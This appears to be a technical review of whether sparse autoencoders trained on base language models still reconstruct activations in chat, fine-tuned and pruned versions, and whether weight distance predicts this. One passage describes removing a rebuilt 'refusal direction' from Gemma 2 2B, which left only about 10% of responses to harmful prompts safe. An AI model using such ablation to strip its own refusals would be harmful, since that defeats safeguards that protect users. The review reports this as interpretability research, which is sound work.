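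Wang has done the interpolation on other models, though he measured loss on Wikipedia text rather than SAE error. For four ordinary pairs, the loss fell smoothly from the instruct model to the base model. For Qwen2.5 1.5B's code and mathematics versions, it rose by 6.7 to 7.8 partway. If Gemma v1 has a similar barrier, the models in the middle don't work properly, and we could learn little about the base or chat model from an SAE's failure on them.

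Setting all of Llama 3.2 1B's layers to their base values raised the loss by about 2.7, probably because the embeddings and final normalisation stayed at their instruct values. A test on Gemma should set the embeddings to their base values as well.

One untried test is to swap parts between the two models one at a time. The input to an SAE at layer 9 depends on nineteen main parts: the shared embedding matrix, and the attention block and MLP of each of the first nine layers. Researchers would copy each part from the chat model into the base model and run the base SAE, then restore each part of the chat model to its base values and run the SAE again. If one or two parts cause most of the error, the total weight distance is mostly incidental. If the error builds up gradually over many parts, the July explanation looks better.

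Swaps of this kind don't necessarily do serious damage to a model's performance. To save memory, Wang ran pairs of models that shared some of their layers. When the two versions of Gemma 2 2B shared 12 of their 26 layers, they kept at least 94% of their original scores on three of four benchmarks and 87 to 91% on the fourth. Wang didn't run an SAE on the models with shared layers.

**Rescaling the activations (untried).** This is the norm test with a single fitted constant, and the asymmetry is a reason to run it in both directions. If the chat model's activations differ only in being longer, the best constant for the base SAE on the chat model should be roughly the inverse of the best constant for the chat SAE on the base model, and each SAE should score close to what it scores on the model it was trained on. If rescaling restores the score in only one direction, scale isn't the main problem.

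**Fitting a rotation (untried for this pair).** Collect both models' activations on the same tokens, subtract each model's average, and find the orthogonal matrix R that brings the chat activations closest to the base ones. There is an exact solution. Multiply each base activation by the transpose of the matching chat activation, add up these products, and take the singular value decomposition `U S Vᵀ` of the sum:

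`R = U Vᵀ`

`x̂ = Rᵀ SAE_base(R x)`

Here x and x̂ are measured relative to the chat model's mean, and the base model's mean is added before the SAE runs and subtracted afterwards. R should be fitted on one set of texts and tested on another. If this restores the SAE's performance, the two models represent much the same things in different bases, and the weight distance made the failure look more serious than it was. The closest experiments are McCann's rotations between random seeds and the affine maps that Chen and colleagues fitted between models of different sizes. Because McCann's rotated SAEs also reconstructed noise well, one would need to check that individual latents respond to the same text in both models.

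Kutsyk and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model oneself and measuring how reconstruction loss changes with the amount of compute used, which is untried with SAEs. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compares the weights of four versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 10, 25, 50 and 100% of the Alpaca instructions, with everything else held constant. A similar series starting from Gemma v1 2B, with runs long enough to reach a weight distance of 0.5, would show whether the base model's SAE fails under any fine-tuning that moves the weights that far or only under Google's.

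Another comparison would not require any training. *Gemma* reports results for two versions of Google's instruct model, 1.0 and 1.1. If their weights differ from the base model's by different amounts, running the same base SAE on both would give a second data point.

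## SAE reconstruction on other fine-tuned and pruned models

If large weight changes break SAEs, reconstruction should get worse as a model's weights move further from those of the model the SAE was trained on. Researchers have now run SAEs on many more pairs of models, from ordinary chat versions to models with half their weights set to zero. Reconstruction did not fail as badly on any of these pairs as it did on Gemma v1 2B, so the results mostly show how much weight change an SAE can tolerate.

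### Ordinary chat models

Galichin and colleagues tested six base models and their chat versions: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. They trained TopK SAEs on each base model at about 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth, using 2 billion tokens of pre-training text. Each SAE has 65,536 latents and activates 100 of them per token. They left out BOS and end-of-sequence tokens, so the results describe ordinary tokens.

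Switching to chat text raised FVU more than switching to the chat model did. On the chat models, the base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on those models. If these are percentage points, the gap is close to Mistral 7B's in the July study. The gap overstates the effect of instruction tuning, because the chat SAEs also benefited from training on conversations. But they trained on only a quarter as many tokens as the base SAEs, and might have been further ahead with equal training.

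The Qwen2.5 models lost very little in any of the tests. The paper attributes this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pre-training data, which would explain why switching to chat text did so little harm even on the base model. Switching models may also have had little effect because both Qwen2.5 pairs have unusually small weight distances in Wang's measurements.

Gemma 2 2B is the most useful comparison for Gemma v1 2B. The Gemma 2 2B base SAE added almost the same loss on the base and chat models, while the July base SAE for Gemma v1 2B added 0.45 on the base model and 6.99 on the chat model.

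### Tokens whose activations changed the most

The July researchers had suggested that SAEs transfer because fine-tuning leaves activations nearly unchanged. To check this, Galichin and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of pre-training text through both versions of each model and selected the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share of such tokens across the six models was 13.0% at the early layers, 17.1% at the middle layers and 12.7% at the late layers.

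They then calculated two ratios for the selected tokens. The first, the explained ratio, compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

`explained ratio = mean of ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / mean of ‖x_chat − x_base‖²`

The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A ratio below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the SAE must be reproducing some of what changed between the base and chat activations.

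The authors conclude that the SAEs still reconstruct these tokens well, but the explained ratio alone doesn't establish that, because the error it implies depends on how far the activations moved. If the two activations have equal length and the ratio is 0.5, the squared error is 10% of the activation's squared length at a cosine of 0.9, which is a good reconstruction, but 50% at a cosine of 0.5. The low overall FVU doesn't establish it either, since more than 80% of the tokens behind it changed less. Reporting FVU separately for the selected tokens would show how well the SAEs reconstruct them.

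The second ratio, the intersection ratio, measures how many latents the two activations share:

`intersection ratio = latents active in both / latents active in either`

The Jaccard similarity between the sets of latents active in the base and chat models ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, the two sets share between 18 and 67. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning makes existing latents activate in new places, so the chat model needs few new features and the base model's dictionary still covers most of what it computes.

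Some of this turnover may not reflect a change in what the model represents, because a TopK SAE keeps only the 100 largest activations and a small shift can push the 101st latent above the 100th. Computing the same two ratios for tokens with a cosine above 0.9 would show how much turnover a small shift produces.

The better evidence comes from refusals in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier researchers had found that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones gives an estimate of this direction. Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild it from the decoder directions of the base SAE, using the 64 latents whose activations rose most on harmful instructions. They selected these latents once from the chat model's activations and once from the base model's, and the two sets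 had only 5 latents in common.

| Latents chosen from | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful prompts after removing the rebuilt direction | Refusals of harmless prompts after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | About 70% | Under 5% |

Before the intervention, all responses to harmful prompts were safe. Removing the direction rebuilt from the chat model's latents worked as well as removing the original direction. The base SAE's dictionary therefore contains latents that matter for a behaviour the base model hardly shows. But a cosine of 0.51 means the rebuilt direction accounts for only about a quarter of the original's squared length. The rest could come from base latents outside the 64 or from features that the base SAE lacks.

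These results may not fully apply to Gemma v1 2B, because the six pairs contain few tokens that moved as far as a typical Gemma v1 token did. About one token in seven fell below a cosine of 0.9 in the six pairs, while the average over all tokens was 0.669 between Gemma v1 2B and its Python fine-tune. The six pairs' TopK SAEs also couldn't have failed by activating thousands of latents at once, as the July chat SAE did.

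### The deepest layers

Some SAEs work on a fine-tuned model at most layers but do worse near its output. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang and colleagues studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over many steps. They trained SAEs with identical settings on the base and instruct versions at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27, then ran both sets on the instruct model, which is the full comparison that the definition of transfer requires.

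At the first five of these layers, the two SAEs had nearly the same effect on the model's loss. At layer 27, the base SAE raised the loss more, and the gap was much larger when the instruct model was generating answers to instructions. The authors think the base model's deepest layer lacks directions that the instruct model uses when following instructions.

The reported difference at layer 27 is in loss, so it might not reflect a much larger reconstruction error. An error at that layer affects the model's predictions almost directly, and even a small one can raise the loss substantially if it lies along a direction that determines the next token. The paper's formula for explained variance also tends to make differences between SAEs look smaller, because it doesn't subtract the average activation. Loss is an imperfect measure too, since splicing an SAE into Dream's early layers can lower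 it.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) applied a base-model SAE to the last block of Qwen3-1.7B's instruct version, at the final token of each prompt, just before the model starts to answer a factual question. The SAE explained about 50% of the variance. It comes from Qwen-Scope, the Qwen team's public collection, and activates 50 of its 32,768 latents at a time.

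That is a poor score, but one can't attribute it to instruction tuning without knowing how the SAE does on the base model at the same position. The last block may be hard to reconstruct in any model. In LLaDA-8B, another diffusion model, Wang and colleagues found that SAEs at deeper layers typically needed more active latents to explain the same share of variance. The final token of a chat prompt is also unlike most of the text that a base SAE is trained on.

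An SAE at this layer can also appear to fail because it was given the wrong vector. The Hugging Face library, which Kazei used to run the model, returns a list of hidden states with one entry per layer. The entries after the embeddings are raw residual stream vectors, except the last, which the library records after the final normalisation. The SAE's input should be the vector from before that step, which has an average length of about 1,640 in this model, so Kazei built a separate cache of unnormalised states. His paper also corrects an earlier draft that had mistakenly quoted the lengths of the normalised states.

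Although the SAE left half the variance unexplained, one of its latents could still steer the model. Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added the decoder direction of latent 2191 to the activation at the final prompt token. When the added vector was about half as long as the activation, the most likely first word became the opening of a refusal, such as "As", for all 30 questions. This doesn't show that the latent kept its meaning through fine-tuning. Only a normalisation and the output matrix follow the last block, so any direction that the output matrix maps strongly to "As" would have the same effect.

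Depth doesn't explain the failure on Gemma v1 2B. The two studies of that model used SAEs at layers 6 and 9 of 18, while Dream-7B's base SAEs still worked at layer 23.

### Fine-tuning step by step

Repeated measurements during one training run can show whether an SAE deteriorates gradually or suddenly, which comparing finished chat models can't. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* took such measurements on Gemma 3 1B after every 400 training examples, using a frozen SAE. The SAE came from the instruct model that the training started from, which the paper calls the base model. Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's suite for the Gemma 3 family, includes SAEs for instruct versions, so people who study those models as released don't need a base SAE to transfer. People who fine-tune them further still face the transfer problem.

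These are the cosine similarities to the starting model at layer 22, using the SAE with 262,144 latents:

| Training examples | Activations, logic task | Latents, logic task | Latents, mathematics | Latents, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.971 | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.762 |
| 800 | 0.966 | 0.678 | 0.781 | 0.746 |
| 1,200 | 0.963 | 0.637 | 0.753 | 0.725 |
| 1,600 | 0.962 | 0.602 | 0.718 | 0.716 |
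| 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 | 0.708 | 0.707 |

The latents change quickly at first and then more slowly. In all three tasks, more than half the total drop comes in the first 400 examples. In a fourth task, tool calling, just 50 examples lowered the similarity to 0.873. There is no sudden break at any point, though the models moved only a short distance, with activation similarity never falling below 0.96. The drop was much smaller at earlier layers. After 2,000 logic examples, latent similarity was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.830 at layer 13. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 as the lowest value at layer 22, but its results table gives 0.557.)

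The July study found that SAE reconstruction usually survives fine-tuning, but the author cites it as evidence that reconstruction is poor and sees this drift as agreeing with it. Latent similarity also doesn't measure reconstruction. Suppose a dictionary has two latents with nearly the same decoder direction. If fine-tuning causes a token to activate one instead of the other, the cosine between the old and new latent activations can fall to zero while the reconstruction barely changes. In real models, Galichin and colleagues found that the active latents changed a great deal but overall FVU rose only slightly.

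The SAE's decoder is public, so one could answer the question about reconstruction just by repeating the experiment's training runs and recording FVU and the weight distance from the starting model at each checkpoint.

### Pruning as a larger weight change

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. It can move the weights much further than chat tuning, and the researcher controls exactly how many weights change. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) ran public layer-12 SAEs for the original Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B on pruned versions of these models.

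They compared two methods. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, with a single threshold for all the linear layers. Wanda scores each weight by its size times the norm of the input it multiplies, and removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row of each matrix:

`Wanda score = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖`

Here `X_j` lists the values that input j takes over a sample of text.

| Model | Pruning | FVU | L0 | Perplexity |
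|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 30% | 0.024 | 10.0 | 333 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 | Over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 30% | 0.369 | 52.9 | 2,359 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 0.283 | 93.1 | 489 |
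| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 50% | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 50% | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |

Within each method, removing more weights makes reconstruction worse, as we would expect from the July explanation. But magnitude pruning has a higher FVU than the other method in all four comparisons, even though it moves the weights less, provided that both methods prune the same matrices by the same overall share. Borobia and colleagues don't report weight distances, but this follows from the definitions. Zeroing a weight changes it by its own size, so the squared distance from the original model is the sum of the squares of the removed weights. For a given number of removed weights, magnitude pruning minimizes that sum because it removes the smallest weights in the whole model.

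This is probably because a weight's effect depends on its input. A weight of 0.01 on an input of 100 contributes 1 to the output, while a weight of 0.1 on an input of 1 contributes only 0.1. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight, and Wanda removes the second. Magnitude pruning's single threshold may also cause some of the damage, since it can remove most of the weights from a matrix whose weights are small, whereas Wanda removes the same share of every row. Applying magnitude pruning row by row would separate the two causes.

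The Gemma 3 scores need some caution, because it is surprising that about 11 active latents can explain 98.9% of the variance. Borobia and colleagues' own SAEs, trained at the same layer with 64 active latents and inputs normalised to unit variance, left 36.7% unexplained. A few very large coordinates or outlier tokens may carry most of the raw variance, in which case the low FVU is weak evidence that the SAE reconstructs the rest well. The pruned models are also badly damaged, so an SAE can evidently reconstruct the activations of a model that no longer predicts text properly. At 30% sparsity, Wanda leaves Gemma 3 1B with a higher perplexity than magnitude pruning does, but a lower FVU.

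The Gemma 2 2B models already have a high perplexity of 410 before any pruning. The authors suspect that the short 256-token contexts are partly responsible.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, provide a cleaner test on Gemma 2 2B. They removed 50% of the weights with Wanda, which left the model with a loss of 3.125, or a perplexity of about 23. They also trained new SAEs on the pruned model for comparison. On the residual stream at layer 12, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%. Splicing in the original raised the loss by 0.11, compared with 0.17 for the new one. Transfer was weaker for SAEs on attention output, where the original explained 80.2% of the variance and the new one 85.9%, and on MLP output, where the original explained 63.1% and the new one 75.0%.

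This pruned model is probably much further from the original than Gemma 2 2B's chat version is. If the weights in each row follow a bell curve, removing the smallest half moves the row by about 27% of its norm, and removing the half that Wanda selects can only move it further. Gemma 2 2B's chat version differs from its base by about 5%, and the rough estimate for Gemma v1 2B is 50%. So an SAE can still work after a weight change several times larger than the change from ordinary instruction tuning.

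Fine-tuning that moves the weights as far as pruning does could still do more harm. Wanda removes weights that contribute little to the output, so the activations shift little for the distance moved, whereas gradient descent tends to shift them a lot, as explained earlier. SAE reconstruction also fails differently on the pruned models than on Gemma v1 2B. The FVU on the pruned models never exceeds 0.533, so the SAE always does better than predicting the average activation. Under magnitude pruning at 50%, fewer latents are active than on the original models, whereas on Gemma v1 2B several times too many were active.

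## Predicting transfer from weight distance

Computing a weight distance requires only the two models' weight files, without any text, an SAE or running either model. A distance that reliably predicted transfer would be convenient, but nobody seems to have tested one across many pairs of base and chat models. There are also good reasons to expect the simplest distances to predict failure where an SAE transfers well and to miss real failures.

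### Ways to measure the difference

For a weight matrix W in the base model and its counterpart W′ in the chat model, dW is the difference W′ − W. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W.

| Check | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Frobenius distance | `‖dW‖ / ‖W‖` | Both weight files, read once |
| Ratio of norms | `r = ‖W′‖ / ‖W‖` | Both weight files, read once |
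| Cosine between flattened weights | `c = Σ W_ij W′_ij / (‖W‖ ‖W′‖)` | Both weight files, read once |
| Spectral norm of the difference | largest `‖dW v‖` over unit vectors v | Both weight files, and repeated multiplication by dW |
| Activation-weighted distance | `tr(dW C dWᵀ)`, where C is the average of `x xᵀ` over inputs x | Both weight files, and some text run through the base model |

The first three are tied together:

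`(relative distance)² = 1 + r² − 2rc`

A norm ratio of 1 therefore doesn't by itself show how close two matrices are, because matrices of equal norm can be any distance apart up to twice that norm. The cosine is more informative but hard to interpret. For equal norms, it is about 1 minus half the square of the relative distance, so relative distances of 0.006 and 0.11 give cosines of 0.99998 and 0.994. Wang found cosines above 0.99 in all eight of his base and instruct pairs, even though the weights in some pairs had moved more than ten times as far as in others.

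The spectral norm of dW is the most it can change the output for an input of length 1. If dW is a random 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, its spectral norm is about 1/23 of its Frobenius norm. If dW has rank one, the two norms are equal. Comparing the norms therefore shows how concentrated the change is, but not whether any real input points in the direction that dW stretches most.

Researchers also use other measures, and their values aren't directly comparable. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) divides the summed absolute weight changes by the summed absolute weights of both models, which gives roughly half the value of dividing by one model's weights. By this measure, reinforcement learning changed two models by 0.00143 and 0.00136, less than supervised fine-tuning did with the same amount of data and number of steps.

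Counting the weights that changed is worse, because the count depends on the cut-off for a change. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of parameters changed in every post-trained variant of Qwen3-14B it examined. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports 0.00% for a 14B model after reinforcement learning, because it counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of its tensor's standard deviation.

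The attention and MLP weights in that 14B model changed by about 0.0011 of their norm. Rounding weights from 32 bits to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changes them more, by about 0.0015 of their norm, so both checkpoints should be in the same format before anyone subtracts them.

### Weighting the change by the inputs

The activation-weighted distance comes from asking how far a weight change moves the output on real inputs. For one input x, the squared change in output is:

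`‖dW x‖² = tr(dW x xᵀ dWᵀ)`

Averaging over inputs replaces `x xᵀ` with C. The result is the expected squared change in output if the input stays the same.

Suppose a matrix has one output and two inputs, with C = diag(100, 1). The first input has a mean square of 100 and the second a mean square of 1. Let W = (1, 1), and change one weight by 0.1:

| Change | ‖dW‖ | Expected squared output change |
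|---|---|---|
| First weight, dW = (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1² × 100 = 1 |
| Second weight, dW = (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1² × 1 = 0.01 |

The output moves ten times as far in the first case (a hundred times in squared terms). All four weight-only checks give the same value for both changes.

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, call this quantity the perturbation energy and use it to bound the error of a fixed SAE. Let L be the SAE's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can move per unit of movement in its input. Their bound can be written as:

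`√(new mean squared error) ≤ √(old mean squared error) + (1 + L) √(perturbation energy)`

Pruning is a good way to test this idea because common methods differ in how much of C they use. Magnitude pruning uses none of it, Wanda uses only the diagonal, and SparseGPT uses the full matrix. Gupte and colleagues report that SAE quality drops most under magnitude pruning and that middle layers are the most sensitive under every method.

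The bound is a loose predictor, though. Suppose the old error is 20% of the variance and the energy is 5%. With L = 1, the bound allows a new error of 80%. With L = 10, it allows about 845%, so it can't rule out a collapse even when the energy is small. A high energy doesn't prove that the SAE will fail either, since the bound is only an upper limit. No finite L exists for a JumpReLU SAE, because its latents jump from zero to their threshold value. The paper's main experiments use Gemma Scope's SAEs, which are JumpReLU SAEs.

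The energy also leaves out the shift inherited from earlier layers, because it assumes that each matrix still receives the base model's inputs.

C takes little compute to estimate. Both pruning methods that use it estimate it from 128 samples of text, and it depends only on the base model, so one calculation works for every fine-tuned version. Keeping only the diagonal saves more compute and memory but loses the correlations between inputs. If two inputs are always equal, raising one's weight by 0.1 and lowering the other's by 0.1 doesn't change the output, but the diagonal version still counts both changes in full.

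C also includes the average input, m, which contributes `‖dW m‖²` to the energy through a constant offset in the output. This contribution is worth reporting separately because adjusting `b_dec` can correct the offset but not the rest. A few outlier tokens could dominate C, so C should exclude them when the SAE's scores do.

### False alarms and missed failures

A plain distance wrongly predicts that transfer will fail when the weights change with little or no effect on the activations the SAE takes as input. Shuffling hidden units is the extreme case. A more ordinary case is a change along inputs that hardly vary or rarely occur, like the change to the second weight in the example.

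For example, each token selects one row of the embedding matrix, so C is a diagonal matrix of token frequencies, and the activation-weighted distance is the average squared change in a row, weighted by token frequency. An unweighted distance gives a token that appears once in a million the same weight as "the". In a model like Gemma v1 2B, whose vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, rare tokens could account for much of the measured change.

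Weighting by inputs doesn't remove every false alarm. The SAE reproduces most of a shift along the direction of an active latent, but the energy counts the whole shift. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* makes a similar point about a linear autoencoder that keeps only the directions of largest variance. If it keeps the first of two directions with variances 100 and 1, its error is 1. If fine-tuning doubles both variances, the error doubles, but the autoencoder is still the best of its kind. If fine-tuning instead rotates the high-variance direction by 10 degrees, the error rises to about 4, and refitting would bring it back to 1. The first kind of change can also make a real SAE less accurate, because a real SAE has thresholds.

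Weight distance can miss transfer failures caused by small weight changes that align with common inputs. Such a change can shift the output 45 times as far as a random change of the same norm, and zeroing a single super weight can ruin a model.

A related experiment shows that the size of a weight update alone determines little about its effect on accuracy. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) took the Qwen3-0.6B base model, which solves 59.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, and added a random update to every attention and MLP matrix. Each update had the same Frobenius norm as the real post-training update, so the two resulting models were equally far from the base model in these matrices. The random update lowered accuracy to 4.8%, while the real update raised it to 64.5%.

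Accuracy doesn't measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations, so we can't infer from this which of the two models would cause an SAE to fail. The real update might even shift the activations further if it is better aligned with the inputs. Running the same base SAE on both models would answer this question and directly test whether distance matters apart from direction.

### Which weights to count

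The weight distance should cover only the embedding and the layers before the SAE, because changes in later layers can't affect the SAE's input. Each layer with an SAE therefore needs its own distance.

The embedding, the attention output and the MLP output write to the residual stream, so their energies are in the same units as the variance of the activations that the SAE reads. The query and key matrices feed the attention weights, so including their energies in a single weight distance would mix units. One way around this is to run each of the chat model's layers on the inputs to the corresponding base layer and measure how much the two layers' outputs differ, which captures the changes to every matrix in the layer at once.

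A distance pooled over all weights would also barely reflect the doubling of a normalisation gain, because a layer has only a few thousand gains, compared with tens of millions of other weights. Yet each gain multiplies one coordinate of the input to every matrix that follows the normalisation, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling a whole column in each of those matrices. Training does seem to change the gains little. In the 14B model from *What Broke & Why*, the normalisation weights changed by 0.000005 of their norm, about 200 times less than the MLP weights. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* also found that they changed much less than the embeddings and transformer layers.

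The remedy is to multiply the gains into the matrices that follow before comparing the two models. This weights each gain properly and cancels any change in the gains that the next matrices undo. Without this step, such changes can inflate the distance many times over. Gemma's code stores each gain as its difference from 1, so 1 must be added back first. When a stored value doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the gain rises only 9%, from 1.1 to 1.2.

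### The evidence so far

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (July 2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, present the unusual weight difference as the explanation for the Gemma failure, but not as a tested predictor. Kutsyk and colleagues suggest that one could estimate transfer in advance from either weight deviation or activation similarity. They write that both "anecdotally correlate" with their results and that a more thorough study is needed. Their evidence for weight deviation is very limited, since the only weight comparison of their own that they report is the norm ratio for one matrix. The two studies also use the same Gemma base and instruct models, so together they provide only one independent failure.

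No later study appears to relate measured weight distances to SAE transfer across many base and chat pairs. A small comparison is possible because Wang measured distances for five of the six pairs that Galichin and colleagues tested, ranging from 0.011 to 0.110. The two Qwen2.5 pairs had the smallest distances and lost the least in transfer, but none of the five pairs failed, so the comparison can't show at what distance transfer starts to fail.

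The most suggestive evidence comes from a vision model. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE on the image representations of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and then fine-tuned CLIP to classify images.

| Version of CLIP | FVU of the original SAE | Share of original latents kept |
|---|---|---|
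| Original | 0.22 | 100% |
| Fine-tuned | 1.28 | 19% |
| Fine-tuned, then averaged with the original weights | 0.65 | 43% |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty on changes to the representation | 0.23 | 67% |

Averaging the weights moves the model part of the way back to the original, and the SAE partly recovers, as we'd expect if distance matters within a single pair. But the SAE does better in the last row, where the penalty applies to the activations and doesn't directly limit the weights. The paper doesn't report how far the weights moved in either case. If they moved a long way in the last one, a plain weight distance would have wrongly predicted poor transfer.

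*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* trains Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds on text written by the previous round's model, and trains control models on real text with the same settings and number of steps. The frozen SAEs got steadily worse on Pythia compared with the control. On Gemma, the damage was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19. The paper doesn't report weight distances, which can differ even when the number of steps is the same. Measuring them would show whether the weights of the models trained on generated text had simply moved further than those of the controls.

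Borobia and colleagues fit a statistical predictor, though for pruning. It uses the share of weights removed and how often a latent fires to predict whether that latent will have a close match in an SAE trained on the pruned model. It scored 0.796, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, it predicts matches for individual latents, not reconstruction. The share of weights removed is also a poor stand-in for distance, since plain distance would rank the two pruning methods in the wrong order.

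### Checking activations, or just running the SAE

Comparing activations directly avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is working out how a weight change affects them. The comparison requires both models and a few thousand tokens, but no SAE. For a model with 2 billion parameters, running 4,000 tokens through the first half of both versions takes about 16 trillion arithmetic operations. A data-centre GPU can do this in less than a second, which is less time than it takes to load the weights.

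Cosine similarity between activations correctly predicted whether sparse autoencoders would transfer for the two pairs that Kutsyk and colleagues tested, at 0.669 for Gemma and 0.965 for Mistral. They call it an unproven heuristic, and a high value can be misleading. For example, if all activations share a component of length 10 and each differs from the average by a length of 1, a shift of length 1 is as large as the differences that distinguish tokens, but the cosine is still about 0.995. Cosine similarity also ignores changes in length.

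A better figure is the mean squared activation shift divided by the variance of the base model's activations. In the example it equals 1, a clear sign that transfer may fail. Centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that Morelli and colleagues also report, is less suitable here because rotating the activations doesn't change it but can make an SAE fail.

The direct test is to run the SAE on both the chat and base models with the same text and compare the scores. The base model's score is needed because a poor result on the chat model may only mean that the layer or the text is hard to reconstruct. The July researchers used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. For 100,000 tokens, a clean, a spliced and a zeroed pass on both versions of a 2-billion-parameter model would take about 2.4 quadrillion operations and run in under a minute on the same GPU. Measuring FVU alone requires running only the layers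 before the SAE, and the result stabilizes with far fewer tokens.

| Check | Needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weight distance | Two weight files | Ignores which inputs occur |
| Activation-weighted distance | Two weight files, C from the base model | Ignores inherited shifts and the SAE |
| Activation shift | Both models, a few thousand tokens | Ignores the SAE |
| Direct test | Both models, the SAE, up to 100,000 tokens | Needs an SAE |

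Anyone who has the SAE and can run the model should test transfer directly. Comparing weights instead saves at most a few minutes, and a surprising result would still require the direct test to confirm it.

Weight checks are more useful for screening. Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, hosts more than a million, and many are fine-tunes of a few base models. After storing C once for each base model, a researcher could rank thousands of these fine-tunes from their weight files and run the SAE only on a sample from each part of the ranking. Many fine-tunes are LoRA adapters, small files that store dW as a product of two thin matrices, so the calculation takes even less computation.

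A weight check can also guarantee transfer, but only if every weight before the SAE's layer is identical in the two models. This can happen when someone has fine-tuned only the later layers, but it won't happen after full post-training. Wang found that only 2 of 339 tensors were identical between the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 7B, and none of 291 were for Llama 3.1 8B.

Weight distance can also be used before any SAE exists, when a team has to decide whether one suite trained on the base model will be enough for its chat versions too. The activation shift is still the better guide if the team can run both models. Weight distance is a fallback for when it can't, or a reason to look more closely.

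### How to validate a predictor

The main difficulty is finding enough failures. Across the July study and Galichin and colleagues' six pairs, SAEs transferred in eight of nine cases, so a rule that always predicted success would be right 89% of the time. A validation study should therefore report missed failures and false alarms separately rather than overall accuracy.

The number of failures also limits what the study can conclude. If a predictor correctly flags three out of three failures, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37% (at 95% confidence). If it flags every failure in a larger sample, that lower bound rises to 74% with ten failures and 90% with thirty. Ordinary chat models won't provide that many failures. The researchers would have to create some by fine-tuning for much longer, continuing pre-training on code or another language, or extrapolating the weights beyond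 the chat model. They would need to report results for these models separately from those for released models, since a predictor could detect artificial failures but miss natural ones.

The pairs should include several developers, sizes from under 1 billion to at least 9 billion parameters, and both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Two kinds of control would help to separate distance from other causes:

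- For each real update, a random update with the same norm in every matrix, as in the Qwen3 experiment. If distance determines transfer, both should damage the SAE equally.
- For each fine-tuned model, another trained for the same number of steps on ordinary text, as in the self-consuming study.

Each pair needs SAEs at an early, a middle and a late layer, with weight distance measured only up to the layer in question. Results from the same pair are not independent, so three layers from each of ten pairs count as ten cases, not thirty. Training two or three SAEs from different seeds at some layers would show how much of the variation comes from the SAEs themselves.

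The study should use one rule for outlier tokens in all models, such as removing any token whose norm in either model is more than five times the median. The July thresholds varied too much to compare model families. The study should also publish the scores with outliers included, because a user who applies the SAE to every token will be applying it to outliers too.

Transfer has to be defined before anyone sees the results. Suppose the base SAE passes if its explained variance on the chat model is within 10 percentage points of the chat SAE's. In the July data, Mistral passes with a gap of 8 points and Qwen fails with a gap of 17. If the limit were 20 points, both would pass. Gemma fails under any reasonable limit, but a predictor's score on milder cases would depend heavily on the limit chosen. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) shows one way to set such a limit. It uses an SAE's own FVU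 to decide when to trust that SAE on new images. It sets the cut-off at a chosen quantile of FVU on unlabelled training images, then applies it to other data sets.

This definition requires an SAE for every chat model, and training them would normally take the most compute. Training the base SAE a little further on the chat model, as the July researchers did, could reduce that compute. This shortcut would need checking on a few of the failed transfers, where more training may be necessary.

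The researchers would then choose each predictor's cut-off on some model families and test it, unchanged, on others. Holding out whole families matters because models in a family often share their architecture and much of their training recipe, so a cut-off fitted to one model could work on the rest only because they are similar. The researchers would test plain distance, activation-weighted distance and activation shift on the same held-out pairs. Saving a few minutes by using plain distance matters little if it misses failures that activation shift detects.
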